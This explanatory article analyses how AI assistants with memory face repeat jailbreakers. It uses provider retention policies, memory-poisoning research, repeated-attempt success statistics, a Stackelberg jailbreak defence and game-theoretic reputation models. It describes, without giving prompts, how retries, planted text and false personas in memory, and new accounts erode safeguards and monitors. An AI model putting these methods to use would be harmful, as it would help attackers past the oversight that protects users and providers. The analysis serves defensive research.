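# Persistent adversarial users and AI models with memory

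## Assistants that remember and users who return

Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, programs that read text and continue it. Talking to a model does not change it, so whatever it takes into account in a reply must be in its context, the text it reads before replying. In early versions of these products, the context held little more than the current conversation, so when a person closed one chat and opened another, the assistant had no information about them.

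Most assistants now keep some information between conversations. Providers, the companies that run the models and set their safeguards, store notes on users and add them to the context of later conversations. Developers also build agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a file system. Some agents run for months and keep files about their own character and duties. Nearly everyone who returns to these systems wants ordinary help, but a small number return to get the model to do things the provider forbids. Because of memory, what these users wrote last month may still affect the replies they get today. Memory also changes what the provider can find out about them.

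A session is one conversation or task, from start to end. Stored memory is information that a system keeps after a session ends and adds to the context of later sessions. A stateless system uses only the current request or conversation, while a stateful system also uses earlier ones. One product can combine both. For example, the assistant may recall a user's job while the filter for harmful requests checks each message separately.

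### Five places for a history

| Where | Who can write to it | Who reads it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | The user, the model, the provider or developer, and the author of any page, file or email the model opens | The model, at every reply | Until the session ends, or until the text outgrows the model's limit and the system condenses it |
| Saved notes about the user | The model, unprompted or on request; the user, by editing | The model in later sessions; the user | Until the user deletes them or the system rewrites them |
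| Retrieval from past chats | Nobody separately: the old chats are the store | The model, when a search brings up a passage | As long as the chats themselves |
| Files an agent keeps about itself | The agent and the person who runs it | The agent, usually at the start of a session | Until one of them changes the file |
| The provider's account records | The provider's systems; the user only through conduct | Automated detectors and human reviewers | Days to years, by the provider's rules |

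All but the last of these reach the model through the context, and their content also comes from it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an agent's memory system as a triple (*S*, *W*, *R*). *S* is the store that persists across sessions, *W* is a write function that maps the context to an update of the store, and *R* is a retrieval function that maps a query to a subset of the stored entries. Since *W* takes the context as input, anyone who can get text into the context has some chance of influencing what the store will hold.

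Dash and colleagues distinguish four ways an entry can be written to memory. The model may obey an explicit instruction to remember something. It may follow a standing instruction from the developer to save whatever seems useful. The system may condense a long session when it reaches its length limit or ends. Or the agent may turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. The instruction fixes the content only in the explicit case; in the other three, the model largely decides what to keep. According to the paper, current systems have no robust way of tracking where a stored entry came from, so a fact supplied by the user can end up alongside one from a stranger's web page.

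Some agent files contain more than notes about the user. They also set the agent's persona, the stable character, role and manner that a model presents. OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, keeps separate files for personality and tone, for facts about the user, and for safety guidelines and memory conventions, along with a long-term memory that it distils from daily notes. The agent reads them at the start of every session, according to NVIDIA's *Workspace Files*. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user writes one set of files and the model writes another from the user's corrections. Anthropic says the model treats both "as context, not enforced configuration", so neither is a hard limit on conduct.

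In the Hermes agent, a fact that the user mentions is available at once as part of the conversation. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* explains that the entry saved from it appears in the system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of the user's messages, from the next session onward. This puts the user's remark in the same block of text as the operator's rules.

### Memory in the main assistants in 2026

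ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The older version of its memory keeps an explicit list of remembered items, while the newer one continually updates a broader summary. Claude adds to a set of short topics during a conversation, and on paid plans it can also search old chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Gemini generates what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) calls "personalized insights" from the user's saved chats. Memory is on by default in Claude's individual plans. Google also made it the default for Gemini in the UK, according to its *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*.

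Recall is also improving. ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and its adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, according to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Better recall applies to everything in the notes, including false information.

Users have considerable control over that content. They can dictate, correct or delete an item, and they can import a whole set from a rival assistant. Google's *Make the switch* describes pasting another assistant's summary of the user into Gemini. Providers also screen what is stored. Claude stores nothing that violates Anthropic's usage policy, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, and Gemini won't save information when Google's systems detect a possible breach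 of its terms, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. This screening keeps forbidden material out of later sessions, but it may also leave out evidence of misuse. If a user asks for forbidden help ten times and mentions a respectable job once, the notes would typically retain the job but probably not the requests.

In ChatGPT and Claude, a saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from, and must be deleted separately. In Gemini, deleting a chat is enough to stop its use for personalisation.

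Providers keep their own records under separate rules. OpenAI schedules a deleted chat for erasure within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations, and may hold a temporary chat (one that stays out of the user's history) for up to 30 days, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours and deletes ordinary ones after 18 months unless the user chooses another period. It keeps human reviewers' copies of chats for up to three years but disconnects them from the account, so they don't add to the user's record. Anthropic normally erases a deleted consumer chat within 30 days. If its automated systems flag a consumer chat as violating its policy, it may keep the chat for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my data?*

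Turning off memory does not stop providers from using conversations for safety. OpenAI reserves the right to make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, and Google continues to use chats to protect itself, its users and the public. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how this works at the account level. Automated systems flag activity, trained staff then review the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time, and a ban may extend to the same person's other accounts.

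Anthropic used to have agreements with some business customers to retain none of their traffic. It ended that option for its most capable models in June 2026 because, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, "some attacks only become visible across multiple requests". It now keeps prompts and replies for at least 30 days on every platform that offers those models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the resulting safeguards as operating over a retained window of use, which makes them stateful in the sense above.

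The provider's records and the model's memory are mostly separate, but some records have reached the model. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, the programmer Willison (2025) describes prompting ChatGPT in May 2025 to print the profile it received at the start of each chat. Along with notes on databases and pelicans, the profile listed the account's age (237 weeks), the number of days of recent activity, and the number of recent messages with "bad interaction quality" (nine of the last 121). The model was therefore receiving a crude record of the user's conduct, though the profile doesn't show how the model used it.

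OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier conversations. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. They expire after a limited time and are separate from personal memory. In internal tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI did not report the baseline rates, so it is hard to tell how many failures remain. The summaries so far cover only those two areas, and the company says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

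### Four kinds of user

A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Researchers usually report a jailbreak's strength as an attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests in a test that the model answers harmfully. If a test contains 200 such requests and the model answers 30 of them harmfully, the rate is 15%. The rate applies only to the method, model and set of requests tested, and it does not measure how often real users succeed.

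A persistent adversarial user repeatedly returns to a model to get it to do things its provider forbids. Such a user can learn from refusals and, if the system has memory, add content to that memory. A one-off attacker has the same aim but tries a prepared method and leaves. That attacker can make little use of stored memory, and the provider has almost no history to consult.

A third party who plants text for the model to read poses a different problem, because the user is then the victim. Dash and colleagues study an attacker who cannot write as the user, read the memory or alter the developer's instructions. This attacker works only through web pages, documents, emails and other material the agent comes across. The planted text and its effects appear in the victim's history, so a provider that judged accounts by their contents alone could blame the wrong person.

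Some users' long chats go wrong even though they aren't trying to manipulate the assistant. For instance, a person in distress may have conversations that grow darker over weeks. Conversations that raise safety concerns such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are extremely rare, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, so small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers substantially. The record of such a user may resemble that of a patient manipulator, because both are long and personal and both show drift, a change in conduct made of steps too small to stand out individually. The two users differ in intent, which the provider has to infer from text and behaviour.

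### A turn, a session and a year

Nadia, an invented user, wants an assistant to write messages that pose as a bank and trick people out of their savings. On the first evening she asks outright and the model refuses. At that point the model has only her one message and any instructions the provider placed before it. The provider knows the account's age, the result of any automated check on the request, and perhaps her subscription and rough location.

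She stays for an hour. She says she trains bank staff to recognise fraud, asks some sensible questions about that work, and returns to the messages. The model now has the whole exchange in its context, including its refusal and a claim about her job that it cannot verify. The provider has the same transcript. A stateless filter would check each request separately, and several of them are harmless, while a stateful filter could connect the later requests with the one the model refused.

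The next day she opens a new chat. If memory is off, the model has no information about her earlier chats, though the provider can still recognize her. If memory is on, the model may see a note that she trains bank staff in fraud prevention. It probably sees nothing about the refusal, and OpenAI built its safety summaries for acute cases, which don't appear to include fraud.

After a year, the assistant's notes describe Nadia as a settled professional with colleagues, deadlines and a preferred tone. Some of this is true, since she has also used the assistant for spreadsheets and holiday plans. Nearly all of it comes from her. The model may also be able to search her old chats if she has kept them.

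How much the provider knows after that year depends heavily on what happened to the chat from the first evening. If Anthropic's systems flagged it, the company could still have the transcript and the score, and a reviewer could compare the first request with the latest one. If nothing flagged the chat and Nadia deleted it, the transcript would normally have been gone within a month or so, while the note about her job remained. If she opens a second account, the model has no memory of her, and the provider has no history for her unless it can link the two accounts.

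A year of use has given Nadia time to shape what the model believes about her, but it has also given the provider a record of her conduct to judge her by. Does memory favour the manipulator or the defender?

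## Repeated attempts as a game between attacker and provider

Nadia can repeat her request tomorrow whether or not the assistant remembers her. Repetition alone changes the odds and what each side has to gain or lose. Game theorists study such situations as repeated games. *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) describes these as games in which players face the same decision again and again under unchanging rules while the history of past moves grows.

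A repeated game is defined by its players, the actions open to each of them, the payoffs from every combination of actions, and what each player observes before acting. A game without a fixed end also needs a discount factor, *d*, between 0 and 1, which is how much a player values the next period relative to this one. A payoff of 1 in every period, starting now, has a total value of 1 + *d* + *d*² + … = 1/(1 − *d*), which is 10 if *d* is 0.9 and 20 if *d* is 0.95. The discount factor can also account for the chance that the relationship ends, so someone who expects to drop the service next month has a low *d* even if they are otherwise patient.

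The players are the user and the provider. In each period the user either asks only for ordinary help or also attempts to get forbidden help. The provider chooses a policy that sets which requests the model should refuse, how closely to watch the account with misuse monitors (systems that score users' traffic for signs of forbidden use), and when to ban someone. The model carries out this policy, with some errors, and is not a third player with its own payoffs. The provider hopes to earn money from honest users for years, and misuse brings lawsuits and erodes public trust. Only the user knows what the help is for, and only the provider knows exactly how its safeguards work.

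### What retrying does to the odds

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. When *p* is 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts therefore gives little protection against someone who can spend an afternoon trying, and even less if they automate the attempts.

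This calculation needs the value of *p* for the particular request, but published attack success rates are usually averages over many requests, which can be very different. If one request in ten succeeds on 10% of attempts and the other nine never succeed, the average success rate for a single attempt is 1%. After 100 attempts at each request, the attacker has broken only 10% of the requests, rather than the 63% calculated from the average. Nadia has a 96% chance of success within 30 attempts if her request is one of those that can succeed, and no chance otherwise.

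This pattern appears in real data in a milder form. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all requests, it usually fell much more slowly, because a few requests with tiny chances of success dominated the average after many attempts. The exception was a small Llama 3 model, which had no such group of very hard requests and was jailbroken on every request within the attempt budget.

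Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the variation between requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests for which all *N* attempts fail then shrinks roughly in proportion to *N* raised to the power −α, where a smaller α means more very hard requests. If α is 0.4, a value they use in a simulation, making ten times as many attempts reduces that share to about 40% of its earlier value. Using 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts to within two percentage points on average, while a simpler estimate was off by 12. A single-attempt score can also mislead about which attack is more dangerous, because one method that did worse than another on the first attempt had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

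Feng and colleagues treat attempts made one after another as equivalent to attempts made all at once. That is reasonable if nothing carries over between attempts, but a refusal stays in the context for the rest of the conversation, and the attacker learns from it, which may raise *p*. The provider may also learn and fix the weakness, or end the series by banning the account.

Banning users when an attempt is detected can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose the provider detects each attempt with probability *q*, whether or not the attempt succeeds, and immediately bans the user for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then *p*/(*p* + *q* − *pq*). If *p* is 1%, even a monitor that detects only 5% of attempts reduces this chance from near certainty to about 17%. But if the attacker can freely return under another name, the original formula applies again.

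Some attackers also need more than one success. A fraudster who wants a steady supply of messages has little use for a method that works once in a hundred attempts. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore counts a request as broken only if all *k* attempts succeed. If each attempt at a given request succeeds with probability *p*, this happens with probability *p*ᵏ, so a method that works 90% of the time passes a ten-attempt test only 35% of the time. The right measure depends on the harm, because one success is enough for an attacker who wants a piece of dangerous information.

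### When honest use pays better

Many attackers also have ordinary uses for the assistant, as Nadia does with her spreadsheets, so they have something to lose. Let honest use be worth *v* per period. An attempt has probability *p* of winning a prize *G*, so its expected gain is *pG*. The provider catches the attempt with probability *q* and bans the account. The user can then give up the service or regain the same standing under a new identity at a restart cost *c*.

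A user who stays honest forever receives *v* in each period. The total is *V* = *v*/(1 − *d*), of which the part that lies in the future is *dV* = *dv*/(1 − *d*). Now suppose that this user makes a single attempt alongside this period's ordinary use and is honest afterwards. The attempt adds *pG*. If the provider catches it, the user loses either the whole future value or the restart cost, and will choose the smaller loss. Honesty is therefore at least as good as the attempt if

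*pG* ≤ *q* × min(*dv*/(1 − *d*), *c*).

If one attempt is not worthwhile for the user, a longer series of attempts is not either, because the user faces the same choice in every later period. The condition also assumes that the user keeps the prize after a ban, which seems right for information or text already on the user's computer.

In the cases below, the expected gain *pG* is 5, honest use is worth 1 per period, and the provider catches half of all attempts.

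| Discount factor | Future value of honest use | Restart cost | Expected loss from an attempt | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 | Very high | 4.5 | No |
| 0.95 | 19 | Very high | 9.5 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 19 | 4 | 2 | No |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0 | 0 | No |

With a high restart cost, a ban starts to deter the user at a discount factor of about 0.91. In this example, it deters a user who expects to stay for twenty periods but not one who expects to stay for ten. If the restart cost is zero, a ban deters no one, however patient the user or reliable the detection, because a banned user loses nothing. Raising the restart cost, for instance by verifying identities, may therefore deter users more than improving the monitor would.

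The condition also fails for users with no honest use to protect. Their *v* is zero, so a ban takes nothing from them, and the provider has to rely on making *p* small. For other users, *v* is only what they would lose by moving to the next-best assistant, which may be very little when several companies offer similar products. Stored memory may raise that loss, since a banned user gives up their accumulated notes, but a user who has exported the notes to a rival product loses less.

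Mistaken bans weaken deterrence too. Suppose the provider bans honest users with probability *f* in each period. Honest users can then expect to keep access for less time, and an attempt raises the risk of a ban only from *f* to *q*. With a very high restart cost, the condition becomes *pG* ≤ (*q* − *f*) × *dV*, where *V* has fallen to *v*/(1 − *d*(1 − *f*)). In the second row of the table, mistaken bans at 2% per period would reduce the expected loss from 9.5 to 6.6, and the user would still do better by staying honest. At 5%, the loss would be 4.4, and the user would do better by making the attempt. Few providers would tolerate so many mistaken bans, but the example shows why a provider cannot strengthen deterrence simply by banning more people.

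### Whether consistent refusal discourages attackers

A provider might hope to discourage attackers without catching them. If the model refuses every time, attackers may conclude that it always will and stop asking. Economists studied a similar strategy in the 1970s and 1980s, in which a chain store tries to deter would-be competitors.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) analyses the version in which a monopolist meets a series of possible entrants, one at a time. If an entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the monopolist gets *a*, which is greater than 1. If it enters and the monopolist gives way, the entrant gets *b*, a number between 0 and 1, and the monopolist gets 0. If the monopolist fights, for example with a price war, the entrant gets *b* − 1, which is a loss, and the monopolist gets −1.

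The economist Reinhard Selten showed that when everyone knows the payoffs, a monopolist cannot frighten off later entrants by fighting the first few, though that seems the obvious strategy. In the last market there is nobody left to frighten, so the monopolist gives way. Fighting in the second-to-last market then achieves nothing, because the last entrant will come in regardless, so the monopolist gives way there too. The same argument applies all the way back to the first market. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, illustrates why this is hard to believe. If the monopolist has fought the first 100 of 1,000 entrants, it seems implausible that the next one should expect it to give way.

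Kreps and Wilson resolve the paradox by supposing that entrants see a small chance that the monopolist is a tough type, one that enjoys fighting. A player's type is hidden, and its reputation is what others believe about its type, given its record. An ordinary monopolist now has a reason to fight early on, because giving way even once would reveal its type and invite every later entrant. With *n* markets left, an entrant stays out if the probability it assigns to the tough type exceeds *b*ⁿ. If *b* is one half, a probability of one in a thousand is enough to keep entrants out as long as more than ten markets remain. The result is the same if a single entrant returns repeatedly, which is closer to the case of a persistent adversarial user.

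Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach a similar result from a different assumption about what entrants are unsure of. In their model, entrants suspect that the firm may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting, whatever its immediate interest. This fits an AI provider rather well, since a trained model applies something like a fixed rule. Fighting early entrants costs the firm money but deters later ones, and the reputation is worth more when the horizon is longer and the discount factor is higher. Some entrants still enter because they expect to profit even if the firm fights.

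The analogy fits ambiguous requests better than plainly criminal ones. Fighting is costly to the monopolist, so others doubt that it will fight. A provider loses almost nothing by refusing a plainly criminal request, so attackers should expect a refusal even if the provider has no reputation for refusing. But refusing ambiguous requests, such as Nadia's questions about training bank staff, annoys honest customers. The provider is therefore tempted to give way, and an attacker may reasonably wonder whether it will.

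*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) gives a bound on how many refusals it would take to establish a reputation, and the bound doesn't depend on the details of the equilibrium. In the model, one long-run player meets a series of opponents who each play once and see all past play. These opponents assign a positive prior probability, μ, to the long-run player being committed forever to the action it would most like to commit to publicly in advance.

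The proof is short, and Wolitzky sets it out in a few lines. Suppose that the provider always refuses, and let θ be the probability of refusal above which an attacker stops trying. Whenever an attacker expects a refusal with probability below θ and then meets one, Bayes' rule divides the probability of the committed type by that expectation, so the probability grows by a factor of at least 1/θ. It starts at μ and cannot exceed 1. The number of periods in which attackers still expect a refusal with probability below θ is therefore at most

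log μ / log θ.

With a prior of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.9, this comes to 21.9, or about 22 periods. These need not be the first 22, and attackers need not come to believe that the provider is truly committed, only that it will refuse. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, turns such a count into a minimum payoff. If the count is 22, the provider gets at least a weighted average of its ideal payoff, with weight *d*²², and its worst payoff from refusing, with the remaining weight. The weight on the ideal payoff is 80% if the provider's discount factor *d* is 0.99, but only 10% if it is 0.9.

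The threshold of 0.9 is favorable to the provider, however, because it applies to an attacker who gains only nine times as much from a success as they lose from a refused attempt. Typing another message takes very little effort, so the ratio could easily be a thousand. The threshold is then about 0.999, and the bound rises from 22 periods to about 2,300.

### Patient attackers, random replies and fading reputations

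The opponents in Fudenberg and Levine's theorem see the whole record. Refusals mostly happen in private chats, so an attacker sees only their own refusals and whatever other people post. If attackers learn nothing from each other's failures, the provider has to convince each of them separately, and the 22 periods become 22 per attacker. Successes probably spread more widely than refusals, because a working jailbreak is worth sharing.

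The theorem also requires opponents who care only about the current period, but a persistent adversarial user cares about later periods too. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) explains that reputation results become weaker as the two players become more alike in patience. A patient opponent may be certain of the long-run player's next action and still not respond as expected, for fear of what that response would trigger later. This difficulty seems minor for refusals, because the natural response to constant refusal is to stop asking, and a user who stops has nothing worse to fear than more refusals.

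Mailath and Samuelson confirm that the reputation effect survives in games of this kind, in which the firm action already holds the opponent to the lowest payoff they can be forced to accept. Their examples include the chain-store game. The effect requires the firm player to be far more patient than the opponent. A large company facing an individual may well meet this condition, though a well-funded criminal group or a foreign intelligence service could be nearly as patient as the company. Patient attackers also place more value on future uses of a jailbreak, so if it keeps working once found, they will accept many more refusals to find it.

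The provider may also be unsure about the attacker. Kreps and Wilson study a version in which the entrant may also be tough, meaning that it profits from entering even when the monopolist fights. Each side then tries to outlast the other, and a player who is not tough gives in with a small probability in each round, so both may take losses for many rounds before one yields. Automated attacks are an example of a tough entrant, since a script loses almost nothing when the model refuses.

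The randomness of a model's replies is a more serious problem. The type in the basic theorem takes the same action every time, whereas a real model might refuse a given request 99% of the time. Later versions of the theorem allow for this, and under them opponents learn to predict the player's actual behaviour. An attacker who learned the 99% refusal rate could correctly infer that 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Trying again is worthwhile whenever the attacker would gain more than 99 times as much from a success as they would lose from a refusal. A provider therefore can't deter attackers for long through a reputation for being firmer than its model is.

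Noise also slows learning. Mailath and Samuelson compare a firm whose effort customers can see with one whose effort they can judge only from a signal that is right two-thirds of the time. Their formulas imply that, with a prior of 0.1, customers could expect poor effort in at most about 3 periods in the first case, but in as many as 41 on average in the second.

Over a longer time, noise can destroy a reputation altogether. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson prove this in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2002 working paper, published 2004) for a player with a reputation for behavior it would not choose if everyone knew its type. Once the others are nearly convinced, one more signal hardly changes their minds, so the player can lapse a little with almost no harm to its reputation. It does so repeatedly, and the accumulated evidence eventually reveals its type. If others could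 observe every action perfectly, the first lapse would expose the player, and fear of exposure could keep it from ever lapsing.

A provider might relax by approving slightly more borderline requests with each update to please customers. An attacker would learn little from any single change, but much from all of them together. The theorem doesn't apply where refusal is in the provider's interest anyway, so a reputation for refusing plainly dangerous requests should last. The theorem is also consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's result, because their bound concerns a patient player's payoff as calculated at the start, and a reputation may fade so late that it hardly affects that payoff.

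Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need a continuing source of doubt about the player's type. Wolitzky reports that even a small chance of the type changing in each period can restore the reputation effect. New model releases may create this doubt, because an attacker can't be sure that the new model is as lenient as the old one. They also give people a reason to try again.

### A leader-and-follower model of jailbreaking

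In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and responds. The deterrence condition above fits this description if users know roughly how the provider operates, because the provider sets the chance of detection and how hard it is to restart, and the user then decides whether to attempt anything. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) applies the idea to the conversation itself. The defender accepts, rejects or redirects a message, and the attacker sees this and chooses the next one. A jailbreak gives the attacker a payoff of 1 and the defender −1, and every other outcome gives both of them 0.

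Because nobody can map all possible conversations, Han and Zhu settle for a local goal. They count a point in the conversation as stable if the current message fails and small variations on it would rarely succeed either. To work towards this, their defence keeps a memory of messages that have already produced jailbreaks. It also simulates what an attacker might send next, adds any simulated message that would succeed, and blocks new messages that closely resemble a stored one. The defence is therefore stateful, and the experiments partly test how much its memory helps.

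Han and Zhu tested the defence on DeepSeek-V3, with five runs per setting. Against an attacker who used earlier results to guide the search, it reduced the average number of successful jailbreaks in 200 rounds from 79.0 to 39.4. Against an unguided attacker, the number fell from 54.4 to 13.3. The defence was sometimes less effective on other models. On Llama 3.1 70B, it reduced the guided attacker's successes in 100 rounds only from 33.8 to 27.2.

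The defender, which remembered past attacks, did slightly better in longer series against the unguided attacker, whose successes fell from about 8% of rounds in the 50-round runs to 7% in the 200-round runs. The guided attacker's success rate instead rose from 10% to about 20%. The runs varied a lot, so the exact figures matter little, but in this experiment the attacker who learned seems to have gained more from the longer series than the defender did.

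As a guide to policy, the game has a basic flaw in its payoffs. A defender that rejects every message gets 0, the best score available, because the game contains no honest users to turn away. Han and Zhu interpret the small number of blocked messages as a sign that the defence is precise, but they did not test it on ordinary requests, so its effect on honest users is unknown. The attacker has no reason to stop, because failed attempts carry no penalty and nobody gets banned. Local stability also gives only limited safety, because the attacker can switch to a completely different approach or open a new account.

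Adding a cost per attempt, a value for honest use and the possibility of a ban would bring Han and Zhu's game close to the deterrence condition, but it would still lack the uncertainty that the reputation models depend on. The other player in their game is always the attacker, whereas a real provider has to judge which of its users are attackers.

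## What a clean record says about a user's intent

A provider can't observe what a user intends, but it can estimate the probability that the user is adversarial and revise the estimate as the user's record grows. This probability is the user's reputation. To revise it by Bayes' rule, the provider divides the probability that an adversarial user would do what this user has just done by the probability that an honest user would, then multiplies the odds that this user is adversarial by the result.

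Suppose that one account in 100 is adversarial, so the odds are 1 to 99. A misuse monitor checks every request. Honest users always pass, and adversarial users pass each ordinary request with probability 0.9. Each clean request then multiplies the odds by 0.9, and after *n* of them the probability that the account is adversarial is

0.01 × 0.9ⁿ / (0.01 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.99).

Twenty clean requests lower the probability that the user is adversarial from 1% to about 0.12%. But if adversarial users can imitate honest ones perfectly, the probability stays at 1% however many clean requests the user makes.

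Real monitors also flag some honest people. If honest users pass 98% of the time, 20 clean requests reduce the probability of bad intent to 0.18%, and a single flag multiplies the odds by five. It then takes about 19 more clean requests to bring the odds back down. Nadia's flag should raise the odds by much more than a factor of five, because honest users hardly ever ask for messages that pose as a bank. Her year of requests about spreadsheets and holiday plans does little to offset it, as long as the provider still has the transcript.

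Reputation is a belief about someone, and trust is a decision to rely on them. In a model by the economist Pei, each buyer sees all of a seller's past results and prefers to trust the seller only when the probability that the seller will make a high effort exceeds a cutoff. The same reputation can therefore justify trusting someone in a small matter but not in a large one.

After a year of notes, the assistant is familiar with Nadia's deadlines and the tone she prefers. Adversarial users have deadlines and preferences too, so this familiarity doesn't change the odds that she is adversarial.

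### Honest until it pays to lie

The calculation above treats an adversary's slips as accidents, but *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models them as choices. A sender has information that a receiver needs, and reports on it. The sender is either a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy with opposed interests, and the receiver can judge which only from the sender's actions. The two meet repeatedly, and the stakes vary randomly from one meeting to the next. Sobel assumes that a friend always tells the truth. The receiver later learns whether each report was true, so a single lie exposes an enemy.

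The enemy has to weigh what a lie would gain now against what credibility is worth later. Suppose the stakes are 1 in nine rounds out of ten and 20 in the other. A lie gains the enemy the full stakes, telling the truth gains nothing, and the discount factor is 0.95. For simplicity, suppose also that the receiver believes every report until the first lie.

At the start of a round, before the stakes are clear, an enemy who saves the lie for a high-stakes round can expect a total of 13.8. Credibility from the next round onward is therefore worth 0.95 × 13.8, or 13.1. Lying in a low-stakes round would gain 1 and forfeit 13.1, so the enemy tells the truth. Lying in a high-stakes round gains 20, which is more than the 13.1 forfeited, so the enemy lies.

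The stakes in the 20 rounds determine how much 20 true reports should reassure the receiver. This enemy lies in one round out of ten, so a receiver who knew nothing about the stakes would again put the probability that the sender is an enemy at 0.12%. If the receiver knows that the stakes were low in all 20 rounds, that probability stays at 1%, because an enemy would have told the truth every time. A single true report in a high-stakes round would prove that the sender is a friend.

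A more careful receiver would grow warier as the stakes rose, and the enemy would then do better by being less predictable. According to Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), a bad advisor in games of this kind sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that trust-building typically comes early in such models and that the later exploitation destroys the trust.

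A user who describes their job and purposes to an assistant is in the position of the sender in Sobel's model, except that the user can choose when to make the dangerous request. Sobel's enemy has to wait until the stakes happen to rise. The provider is also worse off than Sobel's receiver, since it seldom learns whether the user's claims were true or what the user did with the help.

### Starting with small stakes

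The provider controls how much help it gives, just as the lender in a model from Sobel's paper chooses the size of each loan. The borrower, who may be a friend or an enemy, either invests the money or defaults. In equilibrium, the loans grow gradually.

*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) studies partnerships in which neither partner is sure whether the other can be trusted. The partners set the stakes jointly, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. Betrayal benefits the one who betrays, injures the other and ends the relationship. Good types prefer to cooperate as long as their partner does, while bad types will betray at some point. If the stakes start small enough, two good types can cooperate indefinitely, however pessimistic they were about each other at first.

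The bad types reveal themselves quickly if the partners can commit to a plan for raising the stakes, as Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) assumes. They reveal themselves more slowly in the 1999 paper, where the partners can renegotiate the plan as they learn about each other.

*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) models a relationship in which one side sets the stakes and only the other side has a hidden type, which is closer to the situation of a provider and a user. In each period, a principal chooses a level between 0 and 1. If the agent cooperates, both gain in proportion to the level and the game continues. If the agent betrays, the principal loses *c* times the level, the agent gains *x* times the level, and the game ends. Only the agent knows *x*. An agent is a good type if cooperating forever at the full level is worth at least as much to it as betraying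 once at that level.

Bad types time their betrayal by how fast the level is rising. Let a period of cooperation at the full level be worth 1. The agent then prefers betraying now to betraying next period if the level is about to grow by a factor of less than

(*x* − 1) / (*dx*),

where *d* is the discount factor. In Hua and Watson's illustrations, *d* is about 0.905 and the bad types have values of *x* from 11.5 to 30. An agent with an *x* of 30 betrays now if the level is growing by less than 6.8% per period, and one with an *x* of 11.5 does so only if it is growing by less than 0.9%. If the principal raises the level faster than that, these agents have a reason to go on behaving well until there is more to gain.

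The same agents can also produce clean records with very different meanings. In one equilibrium that Hua and Watson construct, every bad type betrays in the first period, so a single cooperative period proves that the agent is good. In another, every bad type waits until the level of trust reaches its maximum in period 30, so 29 clean periods reveal nothing. Hua and Watson rule out both because the principal would want to change the plan partway through. In the first equilibrium, the principal would jump to full trust after one good period, and bad types who foresaw this would have waited. In the equilibria that remain, the level starts low and rises gradually, and the agents with the most to gain from betrayal betray first.

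*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies a person who receives information, much as a user receives an assistant's answers, and who may have a hidden bias in how they act on it. In one example, the game has ten periods and the person is biased with probability 90%. Even a biased person behaves impeccably for the first six periods. Everyone expects this, so the probability that the person is unbiased stays at 10% during those periods. The stakes quadruple each period, so the first six carry only 0.4% of the total.

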